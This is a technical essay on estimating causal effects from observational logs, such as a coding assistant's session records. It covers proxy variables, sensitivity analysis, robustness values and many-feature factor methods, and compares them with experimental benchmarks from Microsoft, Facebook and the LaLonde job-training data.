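It relies on the difference between the logistic and normal curves, which, with suitable scaling, is always less than one percentage point. Few analysts could defend one over the other as the true description of how sessions fail. In simulations, Kong and colleagues' estimates were better than those from naive regression and robust to some errors in the assumed curve, but the researchers still caution that identification comes from the parametric assumptions.

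### Looking for proxies in an assistant's log

Earlier sessions are an obvious source of proxies. A failed session about the same bug suggests that the task is hard, but it may also lead the developer to paste a trace, so it can only be a feature-side proxy. Even then, it must not affect the new session directly, as it would if it left half-finished edits in the code or entries in the assistant's memory.

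A second outcome could serve as the outcome-side proxy if it depends on difficulty but not on the prompt. How long a colleague took to fix a related bug might qualify, unless the colleague reused the assistant's code. The user's rating of the same session doesn't qualify, because the prompt affects the answer the user is rating. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that users' hidden objectives also influence both what they ask and how they judge the response. Adjusting for difficulty wouldn't remove that link.

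*The Promises of Parallel Outcomes* (2020) shows how to use outcomes that the treatment does affect. Under further conditions, several outcomes can identify the effects if they share a confounder with a finite number of levels and are otherwise unrelated. Test results, ratings and discarded code are probably related in other ways, because one bad answer would affect all three.

Features irrelevant to the task could be feature-side proxies, but they must still be related to its difficulty. Typing mistakes might reflect a developer's frustration, but they are part of the model's input and may change its output. Information that isn't in the input, such as the time of day, is safer because it can't directly change the output. The time of day could still affect the final outcome, since tired developers may check code less carefully.

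Text written before the session may be the richest source. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, used language models to infer two proxies for a missing diagnosis from a patient's medical notes. The notes must predate the treatment, and each proxy must come from a different document, because an ambiguous phrase in a shared document could cause the same error in both. In a fully synthetic test with a true effect of 1.3, separate texts gave estimates of 1.304 with one classifier and 1.343 with two. Using the same text for both proxies gave 1.430 and 1.407, respectively.

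They then used real hospital notes with simulated treatments and outcomes. Applying one language model to both documents produced more bias than using two different models, perhaps because the single model gave similar answers regardless of what the notes contained. The choice of documents also mattered, because some nursing and radiology notes both described a patient's lung cancer, which was neither the missing diagnosis nor a recorded variable. For a coding assistant, the documents might be a customer's bug report and an engineer's earlier notes on the same part of the code. If both mentioned a deadline that also led the developer to write a hasty prompt, the proxies would fail in the same way.

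Chen and colleagues check each pair of proxies by its odds ratio, which measures how strongly the two are associated. A value near 1 suggests that at least one proxy carries little information about the confounder, and a very high value suggests that the two share something besides the confounder. Chen and colleagues set the upper limit at 2, and the two pairs of hospital notes that passed gave estimates with low bias. The manager's label and the earlier session are valid proxies by construction, but their odds ratio is 2.04, so they would narrowly fail. Chen and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the analyst's knowledge of the subject.

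Proxies for difficulty may not be enough if the developer's skill is also hidden. In a simulation with two confounders, Miao, Hu and colleagues gave the standard proxy method only one proxy of each kind. Its estimates were biased for four of the five confounded features.

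## What can a sensitivity analysis say, and how precise is it?

If a log contains no valid proxies, an analyst can still calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain an apparent effect. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used such a calculation to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer, arguing that a hidden factor would have to be implausibly strong to produce it. Statisticians have since developed general formulas for a single feature and, more recently, for many features at once.

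### The bias in one feature's effect

In the coding assistant's log, 40% of sessions with a stack trace failed, compared with 17% of the others, and task difficulty produced the whole gap of 23 points. The omitted-variable bias formula shows how:

bias = γδ

Here γ is the difference in failure rates between hard and easy tasks among sessions with the same value of the feature, which is 0.40. The other term, δ, is the difference in the share of hard tasks between sessions with and without a trace, which is 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58. Their product is 0.23.

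Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call these terms the confounder's impact and imbalance. Their example is a survey of Darfur refugees in which people injured in attacks on their villages scored about 0.10 higher on a 0 to 1 scale of support for peace. A sceptic might suspect that people near the centre of a village were more often injured and also had different attitudes. Suppose the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre. To explain the whole difference, people there would have to score about 0.4 higher than other villagers, which seems unlikely in small villages with similar residents.

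Living in the centre is a yes-or-no variable, so both numbers are easy to interpret. A developer's skill has no natural unit, and doubling its scale would halve γ and double δ. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite the formula in terms of shares of variance:

|bias| = √(R²_Y × R²_A / (1 − R²_A)) × s_Y / s_A

R²_A is the share of the feature's variance that the confounder explains after adjustment for any recorded variables. R²_Y is the share of the outcome's variance that it explains after adjustment for those variables and the feature. s_Y and s_A are the standard deviations of the outcome and the feature after the same adjustments. In the log, difficulty explains 34% of the variance in stack traces and 14% of the remaining variance in failure, and the formula again gives 0.23.

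The two shares affect the bias differently. R²_Y can't exceed 1, but R²_A / (1 − R²_A) grows without limit as R²_A approaches 1. If an analyst knows nothing about how strongly the confounder affects the feature, the formula sets no upper limit on the bias. (A failure rate has limits of its own, since it must lie between 0 and 1.)

### Robustness values

Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the calculation in a robustness value, the share a confounder would have to explain of both the feature and the outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero:

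RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Readers can calculate the robustness value of a published result themselves, because f is the feature's t-value divided by the square root of the regression's degrees of freedom. For the stack trace, f is 8.5/√998 = 0.27 and the robustness value is 0.24. A confounder that explains less than 24% of the traces and less than 24% of the failures could not account for the effect. Showing that one of these shares is small isn't enough to rule a confounder out. Difficulty explains only 14% of the failures, but it could still account for the effect because it explains 34% of the traces.

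In the most extreme case, the confounder explains all the remaining variation in failure. It would then need to explain only 6.8% of the variation in traces, which is also the share of the variation in failure that the trace itself explains.

A larger log would not change the robustness value, because the t-value grows with the square root of the sample size. Cinelli and Hazlett also define a stricter version, which measures how much confounding would make the effect statistically insignificant. It is 0.19 for the 1,000 sessions and would approach 0.24 as the log grew.

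Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, estimated how features of 11 million Reddit posts affect the votes and awards they receive. Posts framed as broad prompts for discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score. To read this as a causal effect, they assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the wording and the response once they have adjusted for the author's history, the community and the timing. The large sample makes sampling error small, but it doesn't make this assumption more likely to be true.

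The variance formula also covers several hidden confounders at once, including those with non-linear effects, because a single confounder that explains the same total shares of variance causes at least as much bias.

### What counts as a plausible strength?

Whether 24% is a lot depends on what developers and tasks are like. Analysts usually judge the number by comparing the hidden confounder with a recorded variable. In Darfur, attackers singled out women for sexual violence, so a researcher might argue that nothing unrecorded affected who was harmed within a village as much as gender did. Cinelli and Hazlett show how to turn such a claim into a limit on the bias.

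Using the recorded variable's own shares in the formula can significantly understate the bias, as Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr*, a guide to their software for these calculations. Suppose the programming language explains 30% of the variance in stack traces, and difficulty, which is unrelated to the language, explains another 30%. Adjusting for the language leaves 70% of the variance, and difficulty accounts for 0.30/0.70 = 43% of that. The correct value of R²_A for a confounder "as strong as the language" is therefore 0.43 rather than 0.30.

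There are also several reasonable definitions of "as strong as", and Diegert, Masten and Poirier's *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2026) points out that the data cannot show which is right. They imagine a large pool of relevant variables, a random half of which are recorded. A measure of the unrecorded variables' strength relative to the recorded ones should then be close to 1, and it should rise if fewer variables are recorded. They prove that the most widely used measure in economics, which Emily Oster published in 2019, fails both requirements. When the recorded and unrecorded variables are correlated, it can converge to any number. Cinelli and Hazlett's measure meets both requirements.

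However, companies record prompt length and time of day in usage logs because software can measure them easily, and leave out difficulty and skill because it can't. The missing variables may well matter more than the recorded ones, so "no stronger than anything in the log" is less reassuring than it sounds.

### When the recorded variables are proxies

Two results can have similar robustness values without being equally trustworthy. In *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026) construct two studies with estimated effects of 3.48 and 3.32 and robustness values of 0.83 and 0.84. Both studies adjust for a proxy of the hidden confounder, but the proxy is much more closely related to the treatment in one of them.

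They assume that the proxy equals the confounder plus random error, and that the feature and the proxy are related only through the confounder. After adjustment for the proxy, the remaining bias is

bias = γ × Var(ε) × b / V

where γ is the confounder's effect on the outcome, ε is the error in the proxy, b is the coefficient from a regression of the feature on the proxy, and V is the feature's variance after that regression. Anyone with the log can calculate b/V.

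Suppose a manager scores each task's complexity as a proxy for difficulty, and the score equals difficulty plus an error of variance 1. Difficulty has variance 1 and an effect of 1 on the outcome, and prompt length has a variance of 1 after adjusting for the score. If prompts are 0.1 units longer for each extra point on the score, the estimated effect of prompt length is still biased by 0.1, and difficulty explains 2% of the remaining variation in prompt length. If they are 0.5 units longer, the bias is 0.5 and difficulty explains 50%. A close link between prompt length and the score suggests that difficulty strongly affects prompt length, and adjusting for the score removes only part of that confounding. The link between a feature and a proxy is therefore evidence of how strong the remaining confounding is likely to be, whereas a robustness value shows only how strong it would have to be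 to explain away the estimate.

Dalal and colleagues apply this to smoking in the United States. They used age, race, education and a poverty index to predict which men smoked in surveys from 1971–74 and 2015–16. The chance that their model ranked a random smoker above a random non-smoker rose from 61% to about 70%. For the poverty index, the ratio b/V was close to zero in the earlier survey and between −0.35 and −0.22 in the later one. They conclude that estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer are more sensitive to hidden confounding when they come from recent data.

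The ratio depends on the units of the index, and the men's coefficients, −0.0001 and −0.064, are so far apart that the two surveys may have coded the index differently. The improvement in prediction doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

### What many features add

If a factor model can determine from the correlations among many features how strongly the confounder affects each one, the analyst no longer has to guess. Zheng and colleagues build a sensitivity analysis on this. In their linear model, the distribution of the confounders given the features can be worked out from the feature data, except that the confounders may be rescaled or mixed together, which doesn't change the range of possible effects. They require more than 2m + 1 features for m confounders, so a single confounder needs at least four. The confounders' effect on the outcome remains unknown, because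 the copula, which describes that dependence, can vary without changing the observed data.

In the earlier example, each feature equals task difficulty plus independent noise, both with variance 1. Suppose a regression on ten such features leaves a variance of 1 in the outcome unexplained. Every feature has variance 2 and every pair has covariance 1, from which the analyst can infer that difficulty accounts for half of each feature's variance. The best guess of difficulty is again the sum of the features divided by 11, and its error has variance 1/11.

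If difficulty has an effect of γ on the outcome, this remaining uncertainty contributes γ²/11 to the outcome's unexplained variance. That contribution can't exceed 1, so γ must lie within ±√11, or about ±3.32. Raising one feature by one unit moves the best guess of difficulty by 1/11, so the naive regression's estimate of that feature's effect is biased by at most 3.32/11 ≈ 0.30 in either direction.

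| Change to the features | Shift in expected difficulty | Worst-case bias | Worst-case bias if difficulty explains at most a tenth of the remaining outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one by one unit | 1/11 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Raise all ten by one unit | 10/11 | 3.02 | 0.95 |
| Raise one and lower another | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column multiplies the worst-case bias by √0.1, or 0.32. Suppose the naive estimate is 0.2 for every feature. With no limit on the strength of confounding, the true effect of one feature could be from −0.10 to 0.50, and the effect of raising all ten could be from −1.02 to 5.02. If difficulty explains at most a tenth of the remaining variance, the ranges narrow to about 0.10 to 0.30 for one feature and 1.05 to 2.95 for all ten. In this example, concluding that the features help therefore requires a judgement about difficulty that can't be made from the log.

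Theorem 2 of Zheng and colleagues gives the general bound:

|bias| ≤ σ_Y √R²_Y × ‖Σ^(−1/2) Δμ‖

Δμ is the amount by which the change in the features shifts the confounders' expected values, and Σ is the confounders' covariance matrix among units with the same features. With one confounder, the last factor is the shift in its expected value divided by its remaining standard deviation. As before, R²_Y is the share of the remaining outcome variance that the confounders explain, and σ_Y is the remaining standard deviation of the outcome. In the example with 100 features and a naive estimate of 0.15, the theorem gives a worst-case bias of 0.20, which matches the earlier range of −0.05 to 0.35.

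With only one feature, of variance 2, the analyst could not tell how much of that variance came from difficulty. With a remaining outcome variance of 1 again, the worst-case bias would be 0.71 if difficulty explained half the feature's variance, 2.1 if it explained 90%, and 7.0 if it explained 99%. The covariances among ten features rule out the larger figures.

More features can reduce the worst-case bias for some effects and increase it for others. If the log had 100 such features and the remaining outcome variance were still 1, the worst-case bias would fall to 0.10 for the effect of one feature but rise to 9.95 for the effect of all of them together. If the features determined some confounder exactly, the bias would be bounded only for changes that left that confounder's value the same, which matches the restriction in Wang and Blei's Theorem 8.

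### Why the naive estimate is in the middle

Each possible value of γ fits the data as well as its negative. The possible effects therefore lie symmetrically around the naive estimate, which has a smaller worst-case error than any other single estimate. Zheng and colleagues note that this agrees with Grimmer and colleagues' finding that the deconfounder cannot outperform naive regression in general.

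The naive estimate is in the middle of the range, but it isn't necessarily the most likely value. An analyst often knows the direction of the confounding even when its strength is unknown. In the ten-feature log, all the features rise with difficulty. If the outcome measures failure, and harder tasks fail at least as often as easier ones, γ can't be negative. The true effect of one feature is then between −0.10 and 0.20, which makes the naive estimate of 0.20 the largest possible value.

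Zheng and colleagues also define a robustness value for many features. The factor model already shows how strongly the confounders affect the features, so the value is just the share of the remaining outcome variance that the confounders would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. In the example, a naive estimate of 0.2 has a robustness value of 0.2² × 11 = 44%. For a naive estimate of 0.4, no share would be enough, because even confounders that explained all the remaining variance would leave the effect between 0.10 and 0.70. The method's most useful addition is that it can establish robustness to every possible strength of confounding, which ordinary sensitivity analysis for one feature can't do.

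### How much depends on the assumptions

These ranges don't account for single-cause confounders, such as the product whose plug-in pastes stack traces automatically. With such a confounder, the ranges would be too narrow, and the one-feature formula, which puts no limit on the bias, would again apply to the effect of the traces.

Zheng and colleagues also have to assume a form for the unknown dependence between the outcome and the confounders. They use a Gaussian copula, which assumes that the two are jointly normal among units with the same features, once the outcome is put on a suitable scale. This suits a confounder that consistently raises or consistently lowers the outcome. In a simulation with four features, they tried several other forms, including one in which the outcome first fell and then rose as the confounder increased. All the resulting effects stayed within the Gaussian bounds.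 This is reassuring for similar problems, but they don't prove that it holds generally.

A further assumption is that the confounder has the same effect at every combination of features. For example, one group of prompts might have one feature two units above average, and another might have two features each one unit above. Expected difficulty is 2/11 in both groups, so under this assumption the errors cancel and a comparison of the groups has zero bias. But if difficulty can have a different effect in each group, the error can be as large as 0.60 in each, and the two errors can have opposite signs. The worst-case bias is then 1.21 by Zheng and colleagues' Theorem 3.

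Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a session failed, complicate the calculation in another way. For a ratio of two failure rates, the naive estimate is generally not in the middle of the ratio's range, and the most extreme ratio may occur at an intermediate strength of confounding, so the analyst has to search for the limits numerically.

### Genes and films

Zheng and colleagues applied their method to the data on 227 mice and 17 genes that Miao, Hu and colleagues had analysed. In a naive regression, five genes had estimated effects on body weight that were clearly different from zero. To allow for sampling error, the robustness values in the table are calculated from the end of each 95% interval that is closer to zero.

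| Gene | Naive coefficient | End of interval nearer zero | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gstm2* | 6.54 | 2.02 | 80% |
| *2010002N04Rik* | 9.35 | 1.98 | 29% |
| *Igfbp2* | −7.67 | −3.95 | 17% |
| *Avpr1a* | −5.30 | −0.48 | 2% |
| *Sirpa* | 6.17 | 0.30 | 1% |

Confounders that explained 2% of the remaining variation in weight could account for either of the last two effects. Surprisingly, the interval for *Igfbp2* is the furthest from zero, but its robustness value is much lower than that of *Gstm2*. According to the formula, a unit change in *Igfbp2* must shift the expected values of the confounders about four times as far as a unit change in *Gstm2* does.

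Zheng and colleagues reached a different conclusion about *Igfbp2* when they replaced the linear regression with a flexible model made of decision trees. It was now the only gene with a detectable effect, and raising its expression from the median to the 75th percentile or above lowered weight even if shared confounding explained all the remaining variation. The two analyses consider different changes in expression, but an analyst who ran only one would judge the security of the finding very differently depending on which one it was.

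The number of hidden confounders is also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues give it as two in their main text and three in an appendix caption. The difference matters because Miao, Hu and colleagues had found that no gene's effect remained significant with three confounders.

Zheng and colleagues could calibrate more directly with the film data by hiding a confounder they had measured. They removed each film's budget and estimated the effects of 327 actors on revenue. In the naive regression, 46 actors had a significant effect, but the worst-case ranges for all 46 included zero. Budget explained about 30% of the variance in log revenue. Only Leonardo DiCaprio's robustness value was higher, at 36%, and it fell to 7% after allowing for sampling error. Stan Lee's fell from 14% to 4%. A company could do the same with its log by hiding the most important variable it has recorded and checking which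 conclusions would hold under a confounder of that strength.

### Testing many effects together

Worst-case ranges for separate features can be too pessimistic when taken together, because each range may require a different confounder. Suppose the naive estimates in the ten-feature log are 0.2 for five features and −0.2 for the other five. Any one of these effects could be zero, since the worst-case bias is 0.30. But the confounder shifts all ten estimates by the same amount in the same direction. If it raises them by 0.2, the five positive estimates reflect no real effect, but the other five effects are really −0.4. At least five of the ten features therefore have an effect, though the log doesn't show which five.

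Zheng and colleagues use this connection to look for a single strength and direction of confounding that minimises the total size of the effects. They tested it on a simulated genetic study with 500 variants and three hidden confounders, in which 90% of the true effects were small. The worst-case ranges contained 498 of the 500 true effects but were very wide. The naive estimates ranked a random large effect above a random small one 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The minimising method raised this to 73% with the correct number of factors, 61% with one too few and 64% with one too many. The improvement relies on most effects being small, which the simulation was designed to ensure.

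*Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (Lin and Fogarty, 2025) develops formal tests for a related problem, in which one treatment may affect many outcomes. The method matches people with similar recorded characteristics and assumes that hidden differences change the odds of treatment within a matched group by at most a factor of Γ. For each Γ, it calculates how many of the outcomes in a chosen set the treatment must affect. The guarantee holds for every set at once, so researchers can choose which set to report after seeing the results.

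One analysis of data on the long-term effects of childhood abuse covered alcohol use, closeness to a spouse, anger and agreeableness. The conclusion that abuse affected at least two of these four outcomes withstood more hidden bias than the conclusion that it affected any particular one. For a coding assistant, a similar analysis might show that pasting a stack trace affects at least two of three outcomes: failed tests, low ratings and discarded code. It would not directly show which of many features affect a single outcome. That requires a method like that of Zheng and colleagues.

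### Sensitivity analysis for text

When the feature is a property of a text, the rest of the text contains many possible confounders. For instance, answers with factual errors may also use more inflammatory language, and readers may react to either. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, try to estimate the effect of one property while holding the distribution of everything else in the text fixed. No statistical model can adjust for every detail of the wording, so they adjust for a compressed representation, such as counts of word categories or the list of numbers a language model uses to encode a passage. Whatever the representation leaves out acts as a hidden confounder.

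They adapt a general version of the omitted-variable formula:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ measures how poorly the representation predicts the outcome, and ν measures how much the analysis relies on rare texts, such as those that have the property even though the rest of their wording makes it unlikely. C_Y and C_D describe how much the omitted information would improve predictions of the outcome and the property, respectively. In a linear regression, σν is the ratio s_Y/s_A from the one-feature formula.

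A richer representation usually lowers σ but raises ν, because it misses fewer confounders and makes positivity harder to satisfy. For example, a detailed encoding of a whole prompt might reveal almost perfectly whether the prompt contained a stack trace. Lin and colleagues divide the estimated effect by σν to get a robustness value that accounts for both problems.

In their first test, they simulated the number of "helpful" votes on Amazon reviews from ten categories of words, so the true effects were known. They estimated each category's effect while adjusting for between two and nine of the others. As they adjusted for more categories, the estimates approached the truth and the robustness values rose, because the gain in prediction outweighed the loss of comparable texts. This was a favourable case, because the votes depended only on the ten categories and random noise.

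Their second test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and the benchmark was a clinical trial. They compared a range of representations, and every 95% interval included both the trial's result and zero. The two highest robustness values came from a list of seven health-related attributes extracted by a language model and from a method that combines word categories with a language model's encoding. The combined method's estimate was very close to the trial's result, but the attribute list's estimate was too low. Another encoding gave an estimate nearly as close to the trial's but had only a middling robustness value, so ranking the representations by robustness value was at best a rough guide to their accuracy.

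Lin and colleagues then calibrated the bound for the combined method by removing word categories such as exercise and healing, one at a time, and calculating how much each removal reduced explanatory power. They also masked the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts themselves, which reduced it much more. Even an omission that reduced explanatory power as much as the masking did would not have changed the sign of the estimated effect. But the interval included zero, so sampling error alone could have changed the sign, and the posts don't establish which drug worked better.

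The method assumes that the text contains everything that affects both the property and the outcome. Lin and colleagues point out that this is reasonable when researchers assign texts to readers at random, as they often do when collecting ratings. In a coding log, however, the developer writes the prompt, and their skill affects both its wording and the result. An analyst could let C_Y and C_D stand for skill as well, but masking words in the prompts would give little idea of how large to make these two values.

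## How close do these methods come to the results of experiments?

A sensitivity analysis can't show how strong the hidden confounding is. If someone has also run a randomised experiment on the same question, researchers can measure the remaining bias directly. They estimate the effect from the log alone, then compare it with the experiment's result.

The economist Robert LaLonde made this test famous in 1986. An experiment had found that a job-training programme raised men's annual earnings by $886. LaLonde replaced the randomised control group with men from national surveys and applied the standard adjustments of the time. Many of his estimates were large and negative. The surveyed men earned $14,000 to $19,000 on average in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the men in the experiment.

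Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, re-analysed the data with modern methods. When they restricted the comparison to similar men, the methods gave similar estimates. But a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none is possible, generally failed because the programme appeared to affect earnings from before it began. Several methods can therefore agree even when all of them are confounded.

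The studies below estimate the effect of one feature and adjust for many other recorded variables. The deconfounder instead has to infer an unrecorded confounder from the features under study, so good results in these studies would not be evidence that the deconfounder works.

### One Windows feature, released in two ways

Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a Windows feature that had been available for some months but that few people had switched on. In the first two weeks of December 2022, Microsoft ran an experiment on 435,170 devices whose users had not chosen the feature, and turned it on for a random 2.6% of them. The observational data cover 445,286 similar devices over the same two weeks, including 4.5% whose users had turned the feature on themselves.

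Young and Dillon don't disclose what the feature was. They examine its effect on two measures of device performance: a yes-or-no outcome that the feature was meant to change, and a general performance score. To adjust for differences between users, they had nine kinds of recorded variable:

- total time the device was in use, and time spent in each browser
- how heavily the user had used the device in the past, and for what (gaming or work, for example)
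- region and manufacturer
- three other device characteristics

They compared five estimators. One was ordinary linear regression, and another fitted separate outcome models for devices with and without the feature. Two used the propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a device has the feature given its recorded variables. Matching compares devices with similar scores, while weighting counts a device more heavily if its actual status was unlikely given its score. The fifth, a doubly robust estimator, combines outcome models with weighting and needs only one of the two to be correct. All five assume that no confounder is missing.

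Before estimating anything, Young and Dillon dropped devices with a propensity score below 2.6% or above 97.4%, because these had too few counterparts to compare with. This removed 32% of the observational sample.

| Outcome | Experiment | Log, unadjusted | Log, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| General performance score | +0.21 | +0.55 | +0.21 |
| Targeted outcome (percentage points) | −43 | −53 (before dropping devices) | −54 |

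Adjustment removed nearly all of the bias for the general score, and the 95% intervals of all five estimators included the experimental result. But for the targeted outcome, all five missed the experimental result by a wide margin and were barely closer to it than the raw comparison.

The experiment was too noisy to test the log's estimate precisely. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) points out that experiments are unbiased but can be noisy. This one had a standard error of 0.08 for the general score, so an estimate of 0.10 or 0.30 from the log would also have been consistent with it.

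The benchmark also depends partly on adjustment. Young and Dillon applied the doubly robust estimator to the experiment too, which lowered its result from 0.31 to 0.21. In theory, randomisation makes this adjustment unnecessary, but 11.5% of the devices given the feature belonged to users with low engagement, compared with 15.2% of the others. Young and Dillon consider the groups balanced by a common rule of thumb that ignores sample size, but with about 11,500 devices in the smaller group, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. If the assignment was imperfect, the log and experimental estimates both rely on the same recorded variables to correct for bias, and they could share an error.

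Careless modelling could also make the estimates inaccurate. A random forest with default settings gave a doubly robust estimate of −55 for the general score, with a standard error of 84. Poorly tuned neural networks did no better than the raw comparison. The models that best predicted held-out data also tended to give the most accurate effects, so an analyst can use held-out data to avoid this problem without running an experiment.

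Better modelling did not improve the estimate for the targeted outcome, and Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder. Among devices without the feature, 98.6% had the outcome in both the experimental and observational samples. Among devices with it, 60.1% had the outcome in the experiment, compared with 45.4% where users had chosen the feature themselves.

Another possible explanation is that the feature really had a larger effect on the devices of people who chose it, because they had it for longer or used it more. In that case, the estimate from the log would be roughly right for those users but wrong as a forecast of what would happen if Microsoft turned the feature on for everyone. A coding assistant's optional "careful mode" would raise the same problem if the developers who chose it were the ones it helped most.

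The log was more useful for ranking groups of devices by the size of the effect. Estimates from the log put the groups in the same order as the experiment did, but overstated the reduction. They gave 56 points in the most affected group, where the experiment found 46, and 41 in the least affected, where it found 23.

### Did the diagnostics detect the failure?

Young and Dillon's robustness values measure how strong a hidden confounder would need to be to reduce an effect to zero. The values were 1.3% for the general score and 74.8% for the targeted outcome. The analysis therefore rated the estimate for the general score as fragile and the one for the targeted outcome as robust, although only the first was accurate.

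The difference comes from the size of the effects. The effect on the general score was only 0.03 standard deviations, so even a weak confounder could cancel it. The effect on the targeted outcome was so large that its direction was clear despite an error of 11 points.

When the size of an effect matters, Young and Dillon recommend testing against values other than zero, such as the smallest effect that would make a feature worthwhile. They also found that a hidden confounder as strong as total device use, the most influential recorded confounder for the general score, would move the targeted estimate by only about one point.

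A placebo test also missed the problem. Young and Dillon compared devices without the feature across the two samples and found no detectable difference in either outcome. But the samples differed for devices *with* the feature, which this test leaves out.

The only warning sign was that the recorded variables predicted the outcome poorly. Given two devices with the feature, one with the targeted outcome and one without, a model using all the variables correctly identified the one with the outcome only 54% of the time. Young and Dillon take this as a hint that important causes were missing. This is weak evidence, because an outcome that depends mostly on chance is also hard to predict, and chance would not cause bias.

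Diagnostics are better at detecting a lack of comparable cases. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Netflix in which a language model runs and checks causal analyses. One analysis estimated how trying a new type of entertainment affects whether subscribers stay. The system's estimate was a quarter of the one from a plain regression because it excluded most subscribers, who had almost no chance of being early adopters. No experiment tested whether the smaller estimate was right.

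Chou and colleagues also tested the system on a later version of LaLonde's data. Its median error was 19% with one survey as the comparison group and 52% with the other. With the second survey, so few of the men were comparable that the checking step did not certify the estimate in 19 of 20 runs.

### Thousands of variables, with opposite results

Two studies at Facebook had far more variables than the Windows study. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) estimated how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. In the experiment, Facebook hid such posts from randomly chosen users. People shared a link 0.130% of the time if they saw the friend's post and 0.019% of the time if Facebook hid it, so seeing the post made them 6.8 times as likely to share the link.

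Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with people who had simply not seen a friend share the link. The experimental data contained 220 million pairs of users and links, and the new control group contained 677 million. They estimated propensity scores using different sets of variables and grouped pairs with similar scores.

| Variables used for adjustment | Estimated ratio | Share of the original bias remaining |
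|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 100% |
| Age and gender | 22.5 | 72% |
| Those and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 61% |
| Those and past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 22% |
| Demographics, activity and past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 9% |
| All 3,719 variables | 7.4 | 3% |
| Experiment | 6.8 | – |

The full adjustment gave a result statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. But one well-chosen measure, how often the person had already shared links from the same website, removed more of the bias than the 3,703 measures for other websites.

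This study also comes closest to testing whether many variables can substitute for a missing one. Without the same-website measure, adjusting for sharing from other websites still reduced the remaining bias from 61% to 22%, presumably because it reflected the same interests. The penalised model that Eckles and Bakshy used resembles the factor methods in recommendation systems. However, the sharing variables recorded earlier behaviour and were not the features whose effects the study estimated.

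The methods did much worse in the second study, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), which used 663 advertising experiments with more than 5,000 variables per user and about 7.9 billion observations. Many experiments measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons. In each experiment, Facebook had withheld the ads from a random control group. To imitate an ordinary log, Gordon and colleagues set that group aside and compared people who had seen the ads with eligible people who had not.

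They measured each ad's lift, the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of some action among people who saw it. They used propensity score matching and double machine learning, which combines flexible models of exposure and outcome.

| Outcome | Median lift, experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
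| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Estimates from double machine learning differed significantly from the experimental results in about three-quarters of the comparisons. The method removed at least half of the raw error in 52% to 66% of comparisons, depending on the type of outcome, but increased the error in roughly a fifth.

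### Why adjustment worked for shared links but not for ads

How people came to see each item is part of the explanation. People tend to see links from a website because their friends share their interests, and their own past sharing measures those interests well. This information was missing for websites that few people had shared from before. For the least popular fifth of websites, every adjustment left about as much bias as the raw comparison.

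Ads reach people through an auction each time a page loads. The outcome depends on rival bids, the advertiser's remaining budget and Facebook's latest prediction of how the person will respond. Gordon and colleagues had some of those predictions, but only from the first time the auction considered each user, and most of their other variables dated from before the campaign. People who spend more time online during a campaign see more ads and buy more. Gordon and colleagues therefore call this more a "data problem" than a "model problem".

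The size of the true effect also matters, because an adjustment can be accurate enough to measure a large effect but useless for a small one. In both studies, the analyst must estimate how often exposed people would have acted without the exposure. The full adjustment for shared links put this rate 9% too low, which raised the ratio only from 6.8 to 7.4. If an ad's true lift is 5%, the same 9% error gives an estimate of 15%, three times the true lift.

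But small effects don't account for the whole difference. Adjustment would estimate a 5% lift as 24% if its estimate of the rate without ads were about 15% too low, and a 29% lift as 83% if that estimate were about 30% too low. These figures are rough because they treat the medians as if they came from a single campaign. They still suggest that adjustment left more confounding in the advertising data, despite the larger number of variables.

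For a coding assistant, the equivalent of past sharing might be how often the same developer had used a feature before and how often sessions on the same part of the code had failed. Like an unpopular website, a new feature or codebase would have little of this history.

If software decides who sees what, a company can record each decision. Gordon and colleagues say the log would need all the data required to model whether an ad entered each auction, won it and appeared on the screen. They doubt a company could justify the cost, because Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day.

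*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes a smaller record for algorithms that choose partly at random. For each item shown, the log also records one that the algorithm could have shown instead, and the relative probability of the two. This identifies an average effect even if hidden confounders influence both what users like and which pair of items they might see, because the choice within each pair is random with known odds. A company could use this method to study responses that its assistant samples at random, but not a developer's decision to paste a stack trace, because nobody knows the odds of that decision.

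## What has many-feature adjustment found in records of language-model use?

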